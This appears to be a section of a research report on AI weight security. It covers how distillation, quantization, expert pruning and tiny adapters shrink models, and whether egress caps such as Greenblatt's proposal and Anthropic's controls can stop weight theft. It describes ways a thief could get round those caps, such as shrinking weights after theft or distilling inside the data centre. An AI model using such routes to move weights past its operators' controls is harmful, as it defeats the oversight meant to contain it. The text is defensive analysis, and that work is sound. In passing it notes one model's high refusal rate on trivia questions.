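### Probabilities, written answers and marked attempts

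Training on the teacher's probabilities normally requires its weights, because commercial interfaces return only text and at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in many Llama-style models, produces that many probabilities at every step. The student and teacher also need the same vocabulary, or a way to translate between the two.

A student model can train on the teacher's written answers alone, using them like any other training text, as Alpaca did with answers from OpenAI's model. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn to work through problems in the same way. Each position in the text gives the student one token instead of a full set of probabilities, so the student generally needs more text to learn the same thing.

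The text also has to be varied. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three small Gemma models on answers from a commercial model, with a budget of about 200,000 tokens. Going over a small set of answers about 12 times made all three worse at answering questions. In the largest, the loss rose by 4.85, so it gave each token of the right answer, on average, less than a hundredth of its former probability. When the same budget was spread over nine times as many different answers, the loss of all three fell by about 1. On two other sets of questions, the extra variety reduced the damage but brought no gain. An imitator therefore needs many different answers on the right subjects, and has to query the teacher for each one.

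A student model trained only on its teacher's text hasn't been trained to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, which Zheng and colleagues used to repair their 2-bit models, addresses this by having the teacher correct text the student wrote. It requires the teacher's weights, because the trainer has to run the teacher on the student's text and read the probabilities for every token. Someone with only an ordinary account can ask the teacher to grade or rewrite the student's attempts, but this provides much less information than the probabilities do.

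### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. In simplified form it is:

student loss = teacher loss + G × (A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b)^c

N is the number of parameters in the student, D here is the number of tokens it learns from, and A, B, a, b and c are constants. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. G depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student and grows as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

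A better teacher thus has a lower loss but is harder for the student to imitate. Beyond a certain point, the difficulty of imitation outweighs the lower loss, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size alone determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that this holds only when each teacher has had the most efficient mix of size and training data. Students can also outperform weak teachers. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports further examples.

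Distillation beat ordinary training only when the teacher already existed, or had other uses that justified training it, and the student's training budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data, a model of the same size trained the ordinary way always caught up. Distillation therefore reaches a good result with less data and computing power, but it does not raise the limit on what a given number of parameters can do.

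Distillation can save a lot of compute for someone who already has a strong teacher. Suppose the teacher is the trillion-parameter mixture of experts with 50 billion active parameters, which needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations, and running the teacher over the same tokens takes 2 × 50 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 10²³. The total is about 2.4% of the teacher's training compute, and most of it is used to run the teacher.

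These results come from student models that learned general language from a teacher's output probabilities. They are little evidence of how well an already trained model can learn to reason from written solutions. The largest teacher was also tiny by 2026 standards.

### How much of the teacher's ability students keep

The best-known example of learning from written solutions comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained six existing Qwen and Llama models on them, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% with about a twentieth of the parameters, but the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved only 28.9%. DeepSeek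 also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason by trial and error, without a teacher, and that model solved 47.0%.

As with Alpaca, the students already had general knowledge. The 800,000 examples taught them to use it in long chains of reasoning, which helps in competition mathematics.

More recent comparisons include a control model of the same size as the student. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss on web text for three model families. The last column is calculated from the other three columns.

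| Family | Teacher | Same size, no teacher | Student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.75 | 2.87 | 2.85 | 17% |
| OLMo-2 | 3.41 | 3.67 | 3.44 | 88% |
| Qwen-3 | 3.34 | 3.65 | 3.40 | 81% |

The benefit of a teacher varies widely, even on the same test, and a well-trained small model can outperform a distilled one. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 models predict text published in July 2026. It reports a compression rate, which is the size of the text when compressed using the model's predictions, as a percentage of the original. Lower is better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.79. NVIDIA made two Minitron models with 4.5 billion parameters by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and distilling the original into what was left. These scored 7.71 and 8.13. Qwen3-4B, which is slightly smaller and does not descend from Llama, scored 7.15.

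### Removing experts to keep one domain

Deleting experts from a mixture-of-experts model also reduces its parameter count. The router tends to send different kinds of text to different experts, so someone who wants only one ability may not need all of them. They can run the model on sample text from the chosen domain, record how often the router picks each expert and how much that expert contributes to the output, and delete the experts that contribute least. The router then chooses among the rest. This method doesn't require training a student model from scratch, although some further training can recover part of the lost performance.

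Researchers at the chip company Cerebras reported in October 2025 that they could delete half of the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2 with almost no loss in writing code and using software tools. Cutting individual weights throughout a model usually does more harm. Cheng and colleagues tested the simplest method, which deletes the weights closest to zero, on small Pythia models and found that losses in mathematics and code rose steeply once they removed more than a fifth of the weights. Deleting experts can remove more of a model because the abilities lost are ones the user does not want.

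Experts make up almost all of Kimi K3, so removing half of them would cut its file from 1.56 TB to about 0.83 TB. The volunteer copy that leaves out 64 experts does the same thing on a much smaller scale. Removing experts doesn't change the number of active parameters, so the smaller model needs less memory but about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

This matters for proliferation control because a thief may want only one dangerous ability. But the same cut that preserved coding might not preserve a skill that draws on many fields. Planning a biological attack, for example, might need experts that a sample of biology papers rarely activates.

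### Capability density and the Densing Law

Small models have also improved for reasons that have nothing to do with copying a particular teacher, including better data and longer training. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed a single measure for this progress:

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters

To calculate a model's density, the group trained reference models of different sizes and worked out how test scores rise with size. It set their density at 1. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

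The group plotted the densities of open-weight models by release date and fitted a line to the highest values at each point in time:

ln(density) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since the release of the first LLaMA in February 2023. The preprint, based on 29 models, put A at about 0.007 per day, so density doubles every ln(2) ÷ 0.007 = 99 days, or about 3.3 months. The group named this trend the Densing Law. The later version, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

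At the journal's rate, density grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 3.5) = 10.8 in a year. A skill that takes 70 billion parameters today would need about 6.5 billion a year later, or 5.4 billion at the preprint's rate. At the journal's rate, it would need 0.6 billion after two years and 56 million after three. That last figure is less than half the size of SmolLM2-135M, the worst performer of the 80 models Tan and colleagues tested. For any fixed skill of real difficulty, the trend can't continue for long.

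The law also describes what the best developers achieve with new models and doesn't cover how far anyone can shrink an existing one. The Tsinghua group measured models that developers had pruned or distilled from larger ones, and all except Gemma-2-9B had a lower density than the original. The group suspected that the others had not had enough training after compression.

### How well does the law hold up?

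The result depends heavily on which tests are used. The Tsinghua group used popular benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used questions about obscure facts and found no increase in density.

Tan and colleagues' scores provide a check on the law, although the study was not designed to test it. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023 with 7.2 billion parameters, scored 7.02 on their new text (lower is better). The smallest model to beat it was Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026 with 4.2 billion parameters, which scored 6.98. The number of parameters needed therefore fell by a factor of 1.7 in 29 months, while the law predicts a factor of about 300. Qwen3-4B, released in April 2025, within the period the law covers, scored worse than Mistral 7B. The comparison also favors the newer models, because their training data came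 from closer to the date of the test.

The gains were larger for technical text. On Python code, Spark-X2.5-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, slightly beat Mistral 7B, which has more than four times as many. On news articles, no model smaller than Mistral 7B beat it. Predicting text is a different task from solving problems, and developers may improve their models' problem-solving by training them on exercises that do little to help them predict news. But the two tasks are closely related, since models that predicted technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The gap between 1.7 and 300 is too large to attribute entirely to the choice of task.

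Contamination probably explains some of it. If benchmark questions or close copies get into the training data, a small model can score well without having the skill. The Tsinghua group excluded instruction-trained models partly for this reason, but acknowledged that many developers now mix instruction data into the main training run. Testing on new text avoids most of this problem.

The law also covers only open base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or reason. It leaves out closed models, which may be denser, and methods such as the one DeepSeek used for its students. Those methods might make small models look even denser, but they also make models write much more before answering, so the parameter count understates the compute each answer takes.

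Benjamin and Lawrence, who re-ran Li's analysis in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raised two further objections. The Tsinghua group's reference models were tiny, so the sizes it assigns to strong models depend on a long extrapolation. The trend could also simply reflect developers spending more computing power on small models. *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) offers a theory in which density rises with the computing power used in training.

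The Llama models fit that explanation. The original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 65 × 10⁹ × 1.4 × 10¹² = 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The newer model has about an eighth of the parameters but took about a third more computation to train. If developers get more capability per parameter by using more training compute, small, capable models will be easy to store and run, but training one from scratch will still take many chips.

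The Densing Law is reasonable evidence that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score has been falling fast. Its estimate that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months is a poor guide to how quickly the models needed for a dangerous skill will shrink, because no one has measured capability per parameter for such skills.

### Combining fewer parameters with fewer bits

In theory, the savings from distillation and quantization multiply. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. If a 6.5-billion-parameter model could match it a year later, that model would take up 3.25 GB at 4 bits, 43 times less, and 1.6 GB at 2 bits, 86 times less.

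This assumes that a compressed parameter is worth as much as an uncompressed one. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) drops that assumption. For each storage format, it estimates how much one compressed parameter is worth compared with a 16-bit parameter, based on models trained in that format. The file size for a given ability is then:

bytes = 16-bit parameters needed ÷ value of a compressed parameter × bits ÷ 8

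If a 2-bit parameter were worth 0.6 of a 16-bit one (an illustrative figure), the small model would need 10.8 billion parameters and take up 2.7 GB. The total reduction would be 52-fold instead of 86-fold.

Some parts of a small model are also hard to compress. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) calculates that, with a large memory budget, models get the most ability from having many parameters at the lowest possible precision. With a very small budget, the best precision can be higher, because the tables that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers stay at 16 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token, the input and output tables together contain 525 million parameters and take up 1.05 GB. If the rest of the model has a billion parameters, going from 4 bits to 1 shrinks the whole file by only 24%, from 1.55 GB to 1.18 GB.

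Small models also lose more from the same quantization, as Zheng and colleagues' results showed, and the damage is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues applied the same simple 4-bit rounding to 12 public models and found that the increase in loss varied by a factor of about 100. Getting a student model that quantizes well therefore depends partly on luck or repeated attempts.

DeepSeek's students show how distillation and quantization combine on a demanding task. R1 takes up about 670 GB in the 8-bit form that DeepSeek released, while its 32-billion-parameter student takes up 16 GB at 4 bits, about a fortieth as much. That student scored 7 points lower than R1 on competition mathematics before quantization. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best 4-bit method lowered the Qwen-based students' scores by at most 1.6 points on average. The 1.5-billion-parameter student would fit in less than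 0.6 GB at 3 bits, less than a thousandth of R1's size. But even before quantization, its score on the mathematics competition was nearly two thirds lower than R1's, and quantizing it to 3 bits lowered its scores in Liu and colleagues' tests by 10.7 points on average.

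## The lower limit: stored facts, skills and small updates

A better training method might have preserved more of R1's skill in DeepSeek's smallest student model, so no single experiment can show how small a capable model could be. But no training method can reduce the space needed to store facts below a fixed minimum. A file of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible contents, so a model that reliably recalls a million independent bits of information needs a file of at least a million bits.

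### How many facts fit in a parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used biographies of invented people to measure how close models come to this limit. Software picked each person's details at random from fixed lists, so the amount of information is easy to calculate. A random choice among n equally likely values carries log₂(n) bits.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
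|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no information because the employer determined the city. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on up to 20 million of these biographies. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. After further training, the models could answer questions about the facts as well as recite them. To reach 2 bits, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to 1 bit.

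In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits and each string 704. The strings had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict one well only by memorising it. To measure how much a model had memorised, they took the total number of bits in the strings and subtracted the number needed to write them down using the model. The amount memorised rose as they added strings, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, and the limit was typically about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

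The 3.6 figure is a lower bound on capacity, because ordinary training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. It also counts fragments of memory that would be useless for answering a question. In a third experiment, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had models memorise random labels and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter clearly depends on the set-up, and all three measurements come from models far smaller than commercial ones. For facts that someone wants to use, 2 bits is the most relevant estimate.

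It gives a minimum file size:

bytes = facts × bits per fact ÷ capacity per parameter × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The details of 10 million of the invented people, not counting their names, contain 476 million bits, or 60 MB, and no file that preserves them all can be smaller. A model with a capacity of 2 bits per parameter needs 238 million parameters to store them, which take up 476 MB at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8-bit storage lost none of the facts, so 238 MB would be enough. But when they used GPTQ to go down to 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, so the model would need 680 million parameters and 340 MB. For a model packed with facts, this kind of 4-bit storage therefore requires a larger file than 8-bit storage does. Newer quantization methods might do better, but they couldn't go below 60 MB.

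The same reasoning limits the claim by Brown and colleagues that thieves could compress weights up to 100 times. Compressing 16-bit weights that much leaves 0.16 bits per parameter, so if the original held even 1 bit of facts per parameter, the copy could keep at most 16% of them. Their best-supported result, at 1.15 bits per parameter, doesn't conflict with the limit, since nobody knows how much factual information that small Qwen model stored.

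Real models probably hold much less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter, because they train on web text full of trivia. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of one part biographies to seven parts junk, showing each biography 100 times, the models' capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20. Marking the biographies with a special token, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A model's file may therefore contain a lot of information that a thief doesn't need, but the thief would still have to find a way to remove it.

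### Obscure questions and the size of real models

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* looks for the same limit in real models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, on subjects such as the founding year of a minor museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning. Even if it can guess that a museum opened in the last 500 years, storing the exact year still takes about 9 bits.

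After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Bojie Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

share of questions answered correctly = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixtures of experts, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active count (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so someone who wants all of a model's knowledge needs all of its experts. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as many facts per parameter as a model with 32 experts, even though the 32-expert model used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

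The more important result for compression concerns time. If newer models stored facts more efficiently, they would beat older models of the same size. Bojie Li added release dates to the analysis of 100 open-weight models and found a gain of 0.0013 a month, or 0.13 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law predicts 0.0129. Over a year that is the difference between about 1.6 points and 15. The paper makes the same calculation for four standard tests, using scores that developers published:

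| Test | What it mainly requires | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | General knowledge, with some reasoning | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |
| Knowledge Probes | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |

Bojie Li concludes that a model's parameters hold both procedures, such as solving an equation or following an instruction, and facts. Developers have learned to fit procedures into fewer parameters, but facts cannot be compressed because each one has to be stored separately.

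There is good reason to be wary of this paper. Bojie Li has said that AI agents generated the first version, from April 2026, in about four days and that nobody reviewed it before release. When Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis, they found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range, about threefold either way, is too wide for a security team to judge how large a rival's weights file is.

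The flat time trend is much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the calculation with separate adjustments for each developer and each model family, without the models used to sort the questions into tiers, and under both scoring rules. The trend always stayed within 0.004 a month of zero. The evidence for the other half of the conclusion is weaker, since contamination may explain some of the rise in reasoning scores.

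### Refusals and lookup

The Knowledge Probes score a refusal to answer the same as missing knowledge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, got 51.1%. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Reading size from the fitted line would make Claude Sonnet 4 about 22 times smaller than its predecessor, which is implausible.

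Refusals could also have hidden a real improvement over time, if newer open-weight models refuse more often. But the time trend was also flat, at −0.0010 a month, in the first version of the paper, which subtracted points for wrong answers and so favoured models that refuse when unsure. The two scoring rules are biased in opposite directions on refusals and give nearly the same trend.

Lookup is a more serious problem for anyone hoping that the need to store facts will keep dangerous models large. A small model with a search engine or a copy of the right reference works doesn't need to store what it can read. Bojie Li treats lookup as a possible source of error in the measurement, and takes the low scores on the hardest questions as a sign that the tested models weren't using it. But a thief has no reason to avoid lookup, since public reference works are free to download and the stolen file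 only has to supply the skill of finding and using the facts in them.

The facts of a single field also take up little room. If a field rests on a million rare facts of 50 bits each, a model that stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter needs 25 million parameters to hold them, or 25 MB at 8 bits per parameter. The limit on compressing facts keeps a model with very broad knowledge large, but it does little to stop someone from building a small model that covers one subject, provided they can get the facts from the large model or elsewhere.

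How much protection this leaves depends on the ability, and nobody has measured how much particular dangerous abilities depend on rare facts. Breaking into computer systems seems to be mostly skill. The attacker has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it fails and test the guess, and the facts about a given piece of software are usually in its manual, in public lists of known flaws or in the code itself. Helping to make a biological weapon probably depends more on specific knowledge, some of it practical experience that people rarely write down. A small model could look up the published part, and a large model may not contain the rest either, because what a model can recall depends heavily on how often its training text states it. On 78 of the Knowledge Probes, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

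A model's size therefore best protects knowledge that was in its training data, is hard to find elsewhere and is too extensive for a small model to store. A developer's private collection of expert material might meet all three conditions.

### Adapters and TinyLoRA

Someone who already has a good open-weight model needs only the difference between that model and the one they want. This difference can be far smaller than a complete model.

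An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of an otherwise unchanged model. The most common kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices, and LoRA adds a correction to each one:

W′ = W + AB

W is the original matrix, which training does not change. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million parameters. A has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns, so their product is the same size as W. With r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536 parameters, 0.4% as many as W. With r = 1, the smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They take up 6 MB, compared with 16 GB for the full model.

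Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition that picks out the strongest patterns in W, of which the method keeps the top two. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many of the model's weight matrices can share. Anyone with the public weights can recompute U, Σ and V, and can regenerate the P matrices from an agreed random seed. An adapter with 13 trained numbers at 16 bits each is 26 bytes long, not counting the seed and the settings.

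The researchers trained such adapters with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each mathematics problem several times, and a program rewarded the attempts whose final answer was correct. In their headline result, training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, the test of school-level word problems. The size of that gain is doubtful, because the paper's fuller table lists 88.2% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. From 88.2%, the improvement would be less than 4 points.

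The average score on six mathematics tests, from GSM8K up to the AIME competition, is better evidence. The sizes and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Trained parameters | Size at 16 bits | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 201 KB | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15.2 GB | 55.2 | 100% |

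Some of the tests are short, and an adapter with 49 parameters scored slightly lower than the one with 13, so small differences in this table mean little. Even so, an update of less than 100 bytes provides two thirds of the benefit of retraining the whole model.

### Why so few numbers are enough

Reinforcement learning gives a model very little information, because a reward of right or wrong carries at most one bit. On GSM8K, the researchers used about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or 11 KB. Training on written solutions teaches the model to reproduce every word, including many irrelevant to getting the answer right. With 13 parameters, this kind of training reached only 83% on GSM8K, and in general it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

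Small adapters also work better on larger models. A 16-parameter adapter gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only 29% of the full gain. Morris and colleagues suggest that a handful of parameters might be enough to train trillion-parameter models for many tasks, but the largest models in their main results had about 8 billion. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have needed fewer because its original training data included similar problems.

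Twenty-six bytes (208 bits) is too small to contain a skill. It is enough for the details of four people from Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The model must already have been able to do the mathematics, and Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed its style, for instance by making it write longer answers.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this idea more directly. They gave 120 AIME problems to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and to a copy further trained with reinforcement learning. The original solved 10.0% on a single attempt and the trained copy 19.3%. When the original wrote the answers but used the trained copy's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time, it solved 18.4%. With no other change, making the original begin every answer with "Alright", the trained copy's usual opening,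 raised its score to 13.2%, achieving about a third of the gain from training.

The original model could also solve some of the problems by luck, getting at least one right answer on 30% of them when given 16 attempts at each. Where a program can check the results, as is often possible in programming, someone with a public model that lacks the extra training can therefore partly make up for it by trying repeatedly.

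Similar findings from outside mathematics suggest that the effect is fairly general. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) took five models of up to 14 billion parameters and added one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the output of each chosen layer. They trained only those numbers, to imitate a copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning. This recovered more than 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks, which included science questions and programming. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors trained on an image generator did better than reinforcement learning on the model itself.

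But this compression has a limit. When Cai and colleagues used teachers that were not simply the same model after reinforcement learning, the steering vectors did much worse, and in some cases the student collapsed. The more the teacher's behaviour differed from the student's, the more parameters the update needed. When the difference was large, LoRA did better than steering vectors, and retraining the whole model did better still.

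Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever adds new abilities. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, training can make it do so more reliably. If it can carry out each step but not combine them, it may learn to do so. If it can't carry out the steps, it has to learn them first. The experiments used artificial tasks and three small models, but the distinction is useful for judging risk. A tiny update is a realistic danger when the public model already succeeds occasionally at the dangerous task, but the update will probably have to be much larger if the model never succeeds.

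### What is left to protect when the base model is public

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can't count on the size of the full weights file to protect its work, because only its update to the model is secret. That update may be a few megabytes as a LoRA adapter, and one steering vector per layer of a small model takes up well under one megabyte in total. These files are smaller than many email attachments, so a cap on outgoing data meant to stop terabyte-sized transfers would not stop them.

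Some updates are larger. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured updates in ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains every parameter. In most of its tests, fewer than 1% of the 16-bit parameters changed at each step, because most corrections were too small to survive rounding. Sending only the changes, in compressed form, cut the data by a factor of 60 to 101. For a 671-billion-parameter model, that still leaves between 13 and 22 GB per step, and a training run has hundreds of steps. A thief would have to shrink the finished update first, as Cai and colleagues did with their steering vectors. That requires running the trained model and doing a further round of training, and the thief would want to do both where the company wouldn't notice.

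A closed model built on its own private base is much better protected. An adapter is useless without the exact model it was trained for, so a thief needs the base as well. A small update is also unlikely to turn a public model into the closed one, because two models from separate training runs differ far more than a model and its own retrained copy, and the update would need the full number of bits for any facts that only the closed model contains. Size protects the leading developers' models to the extent that their bases remain better than anything the public can download. Each strong open-weight release reduces what a thief still needs to take.

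The training method is the smallest secret. The recipe for TinyLoRA on GSM8K fits in a short paragraph: a reward for exact answers, four attempts per problem, batches of 64 and three passes through the problems. The researchers picked the learning rate from a list of seven, so passing on their choice takes less than 3 bits. A company may still spend months on failed experiments before it finds such a short recipe.

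A rival who knows only the method still needs a capable base model, suitable problems and the computing power to train on them, whereas a stolen adapter works as soon as someone loads it. But the adapter fits only one base model and loses value when a better one comes out, while someone who knows the method can use it again on the next model.

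## Limiting the data that leaves a server

A leading developer's private model can take up a terabyte or more, and a thief who breaks into the server has to send all of it out over the network. The server's ordinary traffic is mostly text. A 500-word page is about 3 KB, so 1 TB equals more than 300 million pages. An operator can therefore set an egress limit that leaves enough room for customers' answers but makes copying the weights slow.

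### Greenblatt's proposal

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt analyzed whether an operator could cap total uploads tightly enough to stop a model's weights from being stolen, even if intruders had complete control of the servers. A cap is attractive because counting the bytes that pass through a few guarded connections is much easier than securing all the software on a large cluster.

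The proposal works best if a model's total output is small compared with its weights. Greenblatt expected this to be roughly true of a developer's best model, because if customers wanted far more text from a model than it had seen in training, the developer would do better to spend more on training. This reasoning gives only a rough upper limit on output, perhaps 10 to 100 times the number of training tokens, and it doesn't apply to the cheaper models that developers build to handle huge numbers of requests.

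Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. At two bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 TB, 16 times as much as the weights. If the operator could compress them to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up only 10 TB. A thief who took over the entire connection would then need ten times as long to send the weights as the operator needs to send all the books. Early tests on small models got below 1 bit per token, but suggested that reaching 0.1 would take further work.

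Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, estimated a roughly 25% chance that a cap on outgoing data could cheaply force thieves to attack the data centre physically, and a roughly 60% chance that compressing output and restricting uploads would at least be a useful layer of defence.

Greenblatt was less optimistic in a later note, because developers had begun to release smaller models. OpenAI's o1-mini produced 220 tokens per second, which suggested a small model, and he guessed with very low confidence that it had about 100 billion parameters. Developers also have a reason to keep reasoning models small, since each answer takes so many tokens. But users don't need to see the reasoning, so most of those tokens can stay inside the data centre, which partly makes up for the smaller model size. The largest models have since grown again, but they are still far smaller than 100 TB. Kimi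 K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.56 TB.

A thief might also try to distil the model inside the victim's data centre and steal the smaller student. Greenblatt considered this impractical, because training ties up many chips for a long time and someone would probably notice. The 7-billion-parameter student in the earlier example required about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, including those for running the teacher. That would occupy 1,000 chips for about four days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Unless chips were extremely scarce, the thief might find it easier to copy the developer's training code and use it elsewhere. Quantization is a greater worry than distillation for anyone setting a cap, because a thief can do the compute-intensive repair after the theft.

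Egress limits do not stop an intruder from using the model on the operator's own servers. Greenblatt thought such misuse could still cause huge problems, but was probably much less harmful than losing the weights. The operator can end it by regaining control of the servers, but cannot undo a theft of the weights.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 measures in a security standard for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Like Greenblatt, the company reasoned that limiting outgoing traffic turns the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. If its systems detect unusual traffic that might be a theft, they can block it.

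The fuller account, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), called the limits experimental and described a benefit that doesn't depend on file size. To set the limits, engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which also helped them detect intruders. The company saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, in case that becomes necessary.

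The announcement didn't state how much data could leave per day. It described an eventual goal of limits so low that even an attacker who had seriously compromised the company's systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, put egress limits first in a list of ten notable controls, but claimed only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect.

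That phrase is a rare public hint about the size of a closed model, but it doesn't give the number of bits per parameter, so outsiders can't tell how much further a thief could shrink the file.

Anthropic's next report still listed egress limits among its ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. The August report also gave reason to expect more attempts at theft, because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers make it harder to misuse or imitate a model through its ordinary interface.

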